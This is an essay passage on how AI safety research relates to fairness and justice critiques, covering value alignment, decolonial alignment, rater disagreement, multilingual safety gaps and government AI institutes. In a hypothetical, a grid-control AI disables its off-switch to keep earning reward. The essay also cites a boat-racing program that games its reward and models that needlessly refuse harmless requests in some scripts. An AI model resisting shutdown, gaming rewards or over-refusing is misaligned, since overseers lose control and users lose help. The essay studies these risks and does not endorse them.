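Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some work lies outside their definition. Questions about who may legitimately hold power are hard to describe in terms of harm reduction, and accountability is mainly about justice for people a system has already harmed. Their argument therefore supports only the claim that much fairness research is safety research and some has other aims, which is weaker than the conclusion they state.

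### The case for a narrow meaning

Some researchers choose the narrow meaning deliberately. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues whose definition of safety research emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". One reason for this emphasis is that catastrophes may need attention reserved for them, because nobody can produce data on human extinction the way they can document present harms through victims, records and lawsuits.

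Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it often would not. They also observe that work on existing systems is easier to assess. A cautious funder who ranks everything on merit is likely to prefer work she can assess, so their reply does not remove the worry about neglect.

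Another reason to define the field narrowly is expertise. A field that covers every harm from AI has to cover labour, privacy, pollution and elections, and someone who knows how to stop a system from resisting shutdown does not necessarily know employment law. This is a fair argument for having specialists and giving them a precise name, such as "researchers on catastrophic risk", but it does not justify letting them speak for everything the public understands by "safety".

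### When "safety" absorbs justice

Some justice-oriented critics would rather stay outside AI safety. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warns in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that politicians like the word "safety" because it brings rival camps together, and that this may turn claims about justice into paperwork. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who studied how the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from White mobs.

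The administration promised a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers turned to modernising the police and checking that officials followed procedure, and their work helped expand American prisons. Chen fears that activists will likewise end up enforcing audits and risk assessments, with no way to challenge the surveillance and loss of workers' power that make AI profitable.

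One historical parallel cannot show that the word "safety" was responsible, because much else shaped American prisons. The same history counts against the word "fairness". Chen himself writes that many of the reformers Murakawa describes could argue only for a fair system, much as a fairness researcher might correct COMPAS scores without asking how many people a court should detain. The danger seems to come from any goal that an institution can turn into a checklist. Kroll and colleagues, who want more attention to safety, write that audits and documentation can likewise become rituals that reduce no risk.

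Chen does not deny that AI should be safe. His position is compatible with a broad definition of safety as long as nobody takes "safe" to mean "acceptable".

### Two test cases

A government could use face recognition to find members of a persecuted minority. The system could identify them correctly, act only on orders and stop when an official tells it to. It would then be doing what its engineers specified and what the government wants, so Amodei and colleagues would not call the result an accident. The engineers could probably also pass a fairness audit by showing that the system recognises faces equally well in every group.

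The case counts as a safety problem at any scale under the broad definition, but under the narrow one only if the persecution is large enough. Some writers on catastrophic risk do include state surveillance, however. Technical safety work would make things worse, since a more reliable system finds more people. The philosopher Patrick Lin told the Future of Life Institute that aligning AI with whatever values people specify is a good start but not enough, because some people's values are bad. The remedies are to refuse to build the system, to ban it, or to remove the government's power to use it, and none of these follows from calling the case a safety problem.

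A hypothetical system shares out electricity during shortages and treats rich and poor neighbourhoods alike. It learns that it earns no reward while operators have it switched off, so it disables the switch. Later it misreads demand in one region and overloads the grid, and the whole country loses power. An auditor comparing neighbourhoods would find no gap, because they have all lost power. The blackout is an accident in the 2016 sense and a harm in the broad sense, and if it lasts long enough, it is also a catastrophe.

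If an AI system running a power grid caused a blackout and could not be turned off, a justice-oriented critic could point out that the blackout was worst for people who depend on a ventilator at home or cannot afford a generator, and that somebody chose to give the system control of the grid. But involving more people in that decision would not have prevented the failure, because a residents' assembly could have written the whole specification and still been unable to turn the system off.

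## Whose values and whose safety

Safety research and justice-oriented critique meet most directly in alignment, because making a system pursue the right goals requires someone to choose those goals. Even if engineers built a system for running an electricity grid that always followed its specification and always let operators turn it off, someone would still have to decide whose power it should cut first in a shortage.

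Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into a technical and a normative question. The technical question is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values, if any, to encode. Some researchers hope to answer the technical question first and add the values later.

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that the questions are so separate. In reinforcement learning, a system tries to collect as much total reward as it can, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Rights, by contrast, protect a person from certain treatment even when others would gain more than she loses, and engineers may find them hard to guarantee in a system that maximises a total. By choosing a training method, engineers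 may already favour some moral theories over others.

Engineers also cannot avoid the normative question by having a system learn values from human behaviour, because they would have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel compares six things a system might align with.

| The system follows my | It does | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
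| Instructions | what I tell it to do | King Midas gets his gold |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | I may mean harm, or have my facts wrong |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | I may have an addiction, or want to control how other people live |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
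| Interests | what is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as I or my society define it | Somebody has to choose the definition |

Revealed preferences can also hide disadvantage, which matters a great deal to justice-oriented critics. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. A system that learned from their choices would classify them as content. Gabriel favours values because moral principles can combine a person's instructions with limits that protect everyone else. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, not to prove one theory true.

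Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that unfair algorithms and uncontrollable machines are part of the same problem. In a well-known safety example, a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect them and never finished the race, which wasn't what its designers wanted. A parole tool that repeats the racial bias in old records likewise fails to do what a society wants of its courts, and Gabriel and Ghazavi call this "social value misalignment". They add that most alignment research focuses on one person directing one system, while real systems affect many people who disagree. Fairness researchers already study that situation, so safety researchers could learn from them.

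The designers of the boat program agreed about what they wanted it to do, but people who disagree about parole, like those who disagreed about the purpose of the health-care algorithm, may have no shared goal by which to judge the tool. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that the people a system affects should first work out principles that most of them can endorse, in discussions open to all of them. This would provide a shared goal, but it is a political project that engineers cannot complete.

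Much of the technical literature on value alignment does not specify whose values it means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject published up to 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% did not specify which people's values they meant, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. These figures are rough. Two readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and the search began from four papers on training models with human judgements, so a reliance on preferences is to be expected.

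Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searched more broadly and reached a similar conclusion. In 281 papers on language technology, researchers often did not define the population they had in mind. Seventy-five of the papers treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences.

### One moral tradition for everyone

Mohamed and colleagues wrote before companies began training chatbots to follow moral rules. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) of IBM Research extends their account to this training. He argues that colonial rulers suppressed the moral beliefs of the people they ruled and presented Western philosophy as simply rational, and that an AI company does something similar when it treats its own ethics as correct for everyone. He calls this moral absolutism.

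Varshney objects first to closed models. A company that offers its model only as an online service decides what the model will treat as right, and customers can adjust it only superficially. He also objects to the rules themselves. "Helpful", "honest" and "harmless" do not specify whom the model should help or whose harm counts, though they sound like principles nobody could oppose. He traces them to Western philosophies that look for rules valid everywhere. The constitution Anthropic had written for its model Claude drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and he counts this as absolutism too. Paid raters must apply the company's values instead of their own or risk losing pay. Finally, he objects that companies express values as explicit instructions, although many societies teach morality through stories, sculpture or dance.

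Varshney responds by proposing three kinds of openness. Developers should be able to download a model and adjust it to their users' norms. The communities that will use the model should supply its values, and no one should assume that those values hold elsewhere. People should also be able to express values in forms other than commandments.

He adds that the tools must be cheap, and illustrates this with a story from the *Mahabharata*. Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal community, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of the royal instructor who refused to teach him. The instructor then demands his right thumb as a fee, so Ekalavya can no longer use what he learned. An open model that only rich companies can afford to adjust would leave everyone else in a similar position.

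His model for all this is Hindu moral philosophy, which he values for its tradition of argument. It distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, or what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A doctor who believes in honesty may still lie to spare a patient a dangerous shock. Varshney's proposed system would work as follows:

1. Developers start from an open language model.
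2. A community records its values, in stories or art if it prefers, and engineers turn the record into training data.
3. Engineers use the data to train a small add-on, called an adapter, and place it in a public library where others can revise it.
4. When a user writes a message, a selector looks at the message and a description of the social setting, and chooses which adapters to apply.

The adapters make this affordable. A language model contains large grids of numbers. Call one of them W, with d rows and d columns. Full retraining changes every number in W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin grids,

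W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Because W never changes, the selector can switch adapters from one message to the next. If a pregnant woman in Mombasa asked about fasting during Ramadan, it might combine an adapter trained on Kenyan medical guidance with one from a local Muslim community.

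Varshney describes a design but does not test it. By his account, researchers had tried such a selector in earlier alignment work, but not with a language model. Nobody yet knew how to turn a dance into training data, and there were no benchmarks for harms specific to one community. The open-model part of the design already worked. Jacaranda Health, which was developing a maternal-health service in East Africa, had trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili.

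### Relativism, caste and representation

If each community decides what is right, a community that despises its neighbours can build an adapter that makes a model express that contempt. Varshney answers the worry that models with few controls are dangerous by citing research that found the added risk of open models negligible, and he describes dismantling such "paternalistic" arguments as part of decolonisation. He dismisses the worry too quickly, because the people at risk may be a minority within the community or next door to it, and they are not being paternalistic when they ask for protection. The common duties in Hindu thought include not harming living beings, so they could supply a minimum standard. But the design does not require developers to apply it, and Varshney notes that further training can undo an open model's existing alignment.

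A moderate version of Varshney's view is still defensible. Gabriel and Ghazavi suggest basing alignment on a "global overlapping consensus" of principles that people can endorse from within their own traditions. Communities could then differ on everything else. Varshney would ask who drafted the consensus, which is a fair question about any particular draft, but a better one may still be possible.

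Varshney's choice of Hinduism causes more trouble. It is India's majority religion, and Hindu nationalists there have used decolonial arguments to justify violence and legislation against Muslims. Dalits, who are placed at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, have long criticised Hindu texts. Varshney reports all this, calls the nationalists' argument a perversion, and admits that his portrait of Hinduism may be idyllic. He sides with writers who think reformers can separate the philosophy from caste. But the concept he borrows ties a person's duties partly to station and family, as caste rules do. Ekalavya lost his thumb in a society organised around such distinctions. The technical design would work just as well without the concept, so a developer could adopt the adapters without the theology.

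It is also unclear who would speak for a community. Varshney acknowledges that he grew up in the United States with a Hinduism his parents brought from India around 1970. In his design, the developer adjusts the model, not the user. A health organisation is closer to its patients than a company in California is, but its staff could still choose values that the patients reject, and the patients will disagree with one another. An adapter labelled with a community's name hides that disagreement unless its makers record who took part and who dissented.

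### Raters who disagree about safety

Disagreement about values affects even the labelling of a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Most datasets use three to five raters for each conversation and keep only one answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more ratings per conversation to study the disagreement this practice hides.

The researchers chose 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. In the main study, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rated every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as "unsafe". They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

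In-house safety experts had rated the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote would therefore have a much more permissive standard, though it is not clear from these numbers which standard is right.

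Agreement within ethnic groups also varied, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability score. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer. There were only 13 multiracial raters, and all the raters in this part of the study lived in the United States. Some disagreement must also come from carelessness, which is hard to separate from sincere answers. For instance, the researchers dropped people who gave every conversation the same label, but someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe would have done the same.

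The study is more useful as evidence about small panels. Twenty-three of the 104 raters were Black. If a company drew three of the raters at random to judge a conversation, there would be a 47% chance that none of them was Black, in which case the label would not reflect any Black person's view.

### Safety outside English

Companies do most of their safety training in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that models behave less safely and follow instructions less reliably in languages with little training text. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark covering ten languages, in which all four models tested gave more unsafe answers outside English.

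*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together four more recent studies. One tested open models such as Llama and Qwen with 3,150 harmful or borderline requests in ten languages. The models produced more unsafe output in languages with less training text, including Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. Adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each language, improved safety in all ten.

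Another study examined code-mixing, or combining languages within a sentence, as many speakers of Hindi and English do. Models refused harmful requests much less reliably when languages were mixed, including in messages that people wrote naturally. A correction recovered about 80% of the lost safety without full retraining. A third study covered 11 cultures and found that models with acceptable toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Training on those annotators' preferences reduced the problem. The last study found that factual corrections made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

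Banerjee was first author on all four studies, so they reflect one group's work rather than independent findings. Tests on open models also don't show how large the gap is in the leading commercial systems.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages that together have over 1.2 billion speakers. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, while others missed unsafe content. The same prompt received consistent safety judgements across languages in only 12.8% of cases. If that means agreement in all 12 languages, the test is demanding, because a model that independently gave its usual verdict 85% of the time in each language would score only about 14%.

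Measuring the gap is difficult. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake broken grammar for unsafe behaviour. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how well English safety training carries over to other languages, and that most multilingual tests are literal translations, which miss local metaphors and coded insults. A model could pass such a test and still fail to recognise the threats that people in Lagos or Dhaka receive.

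Safety researchers could treat the gap as distributional shift, and fairness researchers could treat it as unequal protection. Justice-oriented critics could ask why companies released the models in these languages without testing them in those languages first. All three groups could support the same fix, so this is one of the easier problems for them to work on together.

### Filters for toxic speech

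The forum's content filter is a made-up example, but real classifiers have made similar errors. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Telling the human labellers which dialect they were reading made them less likely to call a tweet offensive. Aroyo and colleagues cite two later studies. A 2021 study traced the bias from the labellers into the models and reduced it by adding a classifier that recognised the dialect. A 2022 study found that Black and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who belonged to neither group.

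These results are old, and the filters they describe were much simpler than today's language models. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 and found a related prejudice: the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback improved the models' explicit statements about Black people but did not remove this difference. The experiment concerned judgements about speakers, not decisions to delete posts, and companies have since replaced GPT-4. The needless refusals in *IndicSafe* are more recent and closer to a filter's mistake, but they concern different languages. These results give a company good reason to test a new filter on minority dialects, but they do not establish how often current filters fail.

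### A majority vote on a safety rule

Suppose a chatbot's maker asks its 1,000 users to vote on a rule that the chatbot should refuse any message containing an ethnic insult. For 900 users, who vote in favour, the rule is a small improvement because they will see fewer ugly words. The other 100, who vote against it, belong to a minority that often receives such insults. The rule would stop them from using the chatbot, as they do now, to translate threatening messages and write complaints to the police.

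A vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. The obvious correction is to add up the gains and losses. If each of the 900 gains 1, the total depends on how much the 100 lose.

| Loss for each minority user | Total for all users | Result of the vote | Result of adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 − 1,200 = −300 | Adopt | Reject |
| 5 | 900 − 500 = +400 | Adopt | Adopt |
| 2, because they have learned to expect little help | 900 − 200 = +700 | Adopt | Adopt |

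Adding up gains and losses protects the minority in the first row. In the second, it favors a rule under which each minority user loses five times what anyone else gains. The third row shows Sen's problem, because the minority users report a small loss only because nobody has helped them before, and their low expectations are then counted as evidence that the rule does little harm.

Scale makes this worse. Summing allows any loss below 9 for each minority user when there are 1,000 users, and any loss below 999 when there are a million users and 1,000 of them are in the minority.

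Companies do not usually hold such votes, but a common way of training chatbots has a similar effect. Raters see two answers, A and B, and choose one. A second model learns a score r for each answer, so that

P(a rater chooses A) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 90% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the gap between the two answers' scores, r(A) − r(B), is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer for everyone, including people like the 10% who chose B. For a single pair of answers, the gap shows what share of raters preferred A but not how much was at stake for any of them.

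### Gathering values from many people

Several projects have tried to do better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version. To protect smaller groups, the organisers favoured principles that had support from people with different patterns of opinion. They left out statements that divided these groups, such as one on whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual rights. This approach would probably have blocked the rule about insults if the minority had formed an opinion group of its own, but it also leaves the most contested questions to the company.

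Community panels involve fewer people and more discussion. In 2024, Stevie Bergman and colleagues reported on conversations with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what they wanted from language models. A panel of minority users could have explained why they paste insults into the chatbot, and might have proposed a better rule, such as translating an insult but refusing to compose one. A yes-or-no ballot would not have revealed that option. But a small panel cannot represent everyone in a group, and its members have only as much influence as the company gives them.

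Pluralistic alignment means building systems that serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user chooses, or vary its answers in proportion to opinion in the population. In the example, proportional answers would help a minority user with only one threatening message in ten. Letting her choose a setting works much better, because translating a threat for her does not harm the other users. This would not work when someone else asks for insults about her, because the person choosing the setting would not be the person harmed.

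Smart and colleagues argue that even pluralistic alignment treats values as economists do, as individual preferences to measure and maximise. They prefer accounts from anthropology and philosophy in which people form values together and those values change. They also criticise researchers who replace human raters with language models to save time and money. A simulated minority user would reflect the threats such users face only if somebody had already written about them.

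The difficulty in the second row of the table would remain even with better measurement of preferences, because every number there is already accurate. Some preferences also deserve no weight. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare, and Gabriel and Ghazavi note a tendency in poorer countries to give more weight to people of higher status. Many people held this view, but that does not make it defensible. A right to get help with threats would block the rule about insults whatever the totals, and so would a principle that gives priority to the worst off. Neither protection can depend on a vote among the 1,000 users, because the 900 could vote it away.

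## Diversity, policy and resistance as parts of technical practice

A minority that would lose every vote may do better if some of its members help design the system. Mohamed and colleagues include diversity in their critical technical practice for a similar reason, which they contrast with the usual business case that mixed teams work better and earn more.

Justifying inclusion on business grounds makes it depend on an uncertain result. The consultancy McKinsey published several reports linking ethnic diversity among executives to higher profits, but Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024) could not reproduce the link among the large American companies in the S&P 500.

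An engineer on the forum's filter team who speaks Black American English might predict which harmless comments the filter will delete. Under the business case for diversity, she succeeds if the filter improves. In Mohamed and colleagues' version, diversity as a critical practice, she would also ask why the company wants to delete comments automatically, and she could also succeed by persuading the team to drop the project. Either way, she needs some authority over the test set or the decision to launch.

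### What a team's composition changes

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. In "Gender Shades" (2018), they reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit did not cover, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group.

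Buolamwini's experience led her to a fault that the companies had missed or ignored. But she worked outside those companies, and they acted after she published, so her case is better evidence for independent audits than for diverse hiring.

In "Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?", Cowgill and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in software depends on who writes it. About 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's maths test scores. Some received data with the gaps typical of real datasets, some received better data, and others received the flawed data with a reminder or technical advice about bias. Biased predictions came mostly from the data, and the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs.

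They did find that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining programs from different groups improved the predictions. Write σ² for the variance of each program's errors and ρ for the correlation between two programs' errors. If a user averages the two predictions, the variance of the error is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 for two engineers from the same group and 0.6 for two from different groups. Averaging then removes 10% of the variance in the first case and 20% in the second. A mixed team can gain this way even if no member is better than the others at spotting bias.

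But the experiment fixed the goal in advance, so it could not show whether a different team would have chosen a different one. "Who Do We Invent For?" (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021) provides some evidence on this from medicine. Among US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010, all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. Women may also have been more likely to get jobs in that field, which would account for part of the difference. Still, this finding is closer to what Mohamed and colleagues claim than anything in the maths experiment.

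### Participation without power

A company can also include people without letting them decide anything. In "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" when the company uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation: work, consultation and justice. Participation as work includes solving an image puzzle to log in to a website, since the person may be labelling training data, often without knowing it. A focus group is an example of consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power over the result.

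Even a good technical reason for inclusion can lead to exploitation. In 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards. Google wanted its phones to recognise dark faces, the sort of improvement "Gender Shades" had called for. It suspended the collection after the report. Mohamed and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a group gains access to something on terms that harm it.

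Employees can find themselves in a similar position. Google had hired Gebru to help lead a team on AI ethics. She left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In either case, her job had not given her the final say over her team's research.

Consultation can be useful even when participants have no formal power. Users who complained about a toxicity filter, for example, had no such power, but its developers still improved it. Outsiders can usually judge a project by asking what participants could have stopped. If they could have stopped nothing, the company can fairly say that it listened to them, but not that they agreed.

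### An African agenda for AI safety

International rules raise the same problem, since a country can attend a summit but have little influence on the agenda. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America under-represented.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes its own priorities and defines AI safety as a sociotechnical subject that covers serious threats to people and the environment. It takes its categories (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, and gives African cases for each.

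Malicious uses include altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and voice-cloning scams aimed at mobile-money users. Malfunctions include medical tools that stop during power cuts and content moderation that missed hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre jobs, data centres' demand for water, and the electronic waste that reaches places such as Agbogbloshie in Ghana.

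Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, begin instead with what a new model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and improve AI. It sets thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category, leaving it to usage rules and investigations, though Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework later that year. A model could stay below all of OpenAI's thresholds and still cause most of the harms on the African list.

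The two lists do overlap, as Segun and colleagues also discuss cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and terrorists' use of open models. But they also ask who owns the infrastructure, whereas a laboratory would ask how much a model helps an attacker. They mention Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They argue that both could make African countries dependent on foreign suppliers. They also criticise African governments, especially over police use of facial recognition in Uganda, so their account is less open to Táíwò's complaint that decolonial writers leave out Africans' own choices.

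They propose a five-point plan:

- governments base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm;
- an African AI Safety Institute tests local models, studies regional risks and obtains enough computing power to evaluate frontier models;
- schools, universities and civil-society groups teach people how AI works and how it can mislead them;
- an early-warning system looks for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with test sets in more than 25 African languages;
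- the African Union holds an annual forum on AI safety and security, which would also negotiate collectively with technology companies.

The plan for an institute depends on computing power. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. Large automated tests of frontier models, a core activity of existing safety institutes, are therefore hard to run there. An African regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe in Oromo has to rely on tests run by others, which may not exist.

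The early-warning system would make the largest technical difference, because it requires new datasets and methods for languages that safety researchers have largely ignored. It is also the riskiest proposal, because software that searches social media, messages and radio for "incendiary narratives" would be useful to a government that wants to silence its critics. Under the plan, warnings would go to journalists and peacebuilders as well as the authorities. Its human-rights principles include a general call for legal safeguards, but the plan does not specify who would decide what counts as incendiary.

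Some of the evidence in the paper is weak. Of 41 African countries in a global index, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The survey ended in November 2023, before the African Union published its AI strategy, and it counted documents as activity. Kenya did best, with evidence in all three of the survey's categories, but its government framework was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy. The paper's cases of manipulated opinion include rumours about Covid-19 and Ebola, which show that disinformation can kill but not that AI made it worse.

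### Safety, security and bias in official documents

Segun and colleagues feared that powerful countries would focus on the technical side of safety and overlook the social side. The declaration that governments issued in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, had still covered both. It stressed misuse and loss of control, and also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. The document that introduced Britain's AI Safety Institute the same month listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects the institute would evaluate.

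On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but will study AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, although the institute may have done little work on bias in practice.

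Kyle (2025) repeated the explanation ten days later in a letter to the chair of Parliament's technology committee. In a statement of the same date, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The change of name therefore left room for research on loss of control but not on discrimination.

The government could answer that Britain already has an equality regulator, and that an institute with a narrower task will do it better. But that regulator has announced no arrangement to test leading models before their release, as the institute does. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) made a different criticism, objecting to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because frontier models have security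 weaknesses that could endanger the country if the armed forces adopt the models.

The United States also dropped the word "safety". In March 2025 *Wired* reported that a revised agreement for the US AI Safety Institute's research partners removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

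The U.S. Department of Commerce said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its statement does not mention bias or fairness. The department also instructed the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the African Union drew up the model regulations that Segun and colleagues propose, the centre might have to oppose them.

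On 29 May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, also removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium, which had grown to more than 280 organisations. FedScoop noted that the consortium's work had been unclear. One of the consortium's six new task groups has "Bias Effects" in its title, but it works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in models used for intelligence analysis. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Another group will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, which could include discrimination, although NIST did not mention it in its announcement.

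Britain kept part of its AI safety agenda but removed bias from it. The United States stopped using the words "safety" and "bias", though it continued to test for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still treats safety and bias together. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems.

#### New Delhi and the 2026 report

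India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed the nonbinding closing declaration. At the previous summit, in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 countries and organisations. Its subjects include affordable access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It refers to "secure and trusted AI" and recognises the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. It does not contain the words "safety", "bias", "fairness" or "human rights".

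The declaration mostly takes note of voluntary schemes, and gives no country a right to computing power or a say in how a foreign company tests its models. One could still see its emphasis on access and local innovation as the periphery setting the agenda, since both matter most to countries that have little of either. Twelve African states are on the list, but Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana are not.

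Governments also presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) at the summit. The report is limited to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable general-purpose systems. It covers criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

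Segun and colleagues called the 2025 edition the gold standard and used its categories for their own list. The next edition, a year later, set aside two of their main concerns, bias and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly so that the report would complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if governments give the panel's findings as much weight as the report's.

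The scope narrowed even though the contributors included critics and representatives of African countries. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries represented on the advisory panel. Kasirzadeh was one of the writers, and Dobbe and Varshney reviewed drafts informally. It is unclear from these names who favoured the change, but the report left out subjects that many of its contributors study.

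### Māori speech recognition

Some communities build their own systems instead of waiting to be included in someone else's. Mohamed and colleagues call this component resistance, and ask whether AI can help undo inequalities that colonialism left behind. Their example is a 2019 study in which Irene Chen and colleagues used doctors' notes to predict deaths in intensive care and readmissions to psychiatric care. Prediction errors differed by patients' insurance type for both predictions, and by gender for deaths in intensive care. A hospital can use these differences to see where it may be serving poorer patients badly. But the researchers and the hospital held the data, and patients gained no new way to make anyone respond.

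Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, many of them of elders who had grown up with it. From 1867 the colonial government required schools for Māori children to teach in English, and many teachers later punished pupils for speaking te reo. By one estimate, the share of Māori schoolchildren who could speak it fell from 90% in 1913 to less than 5% in 1975. Te Hiku wanted to transcribe its recordings so that learners could search them, but transcribing by hand was slow, and no company sold software that could do it well.

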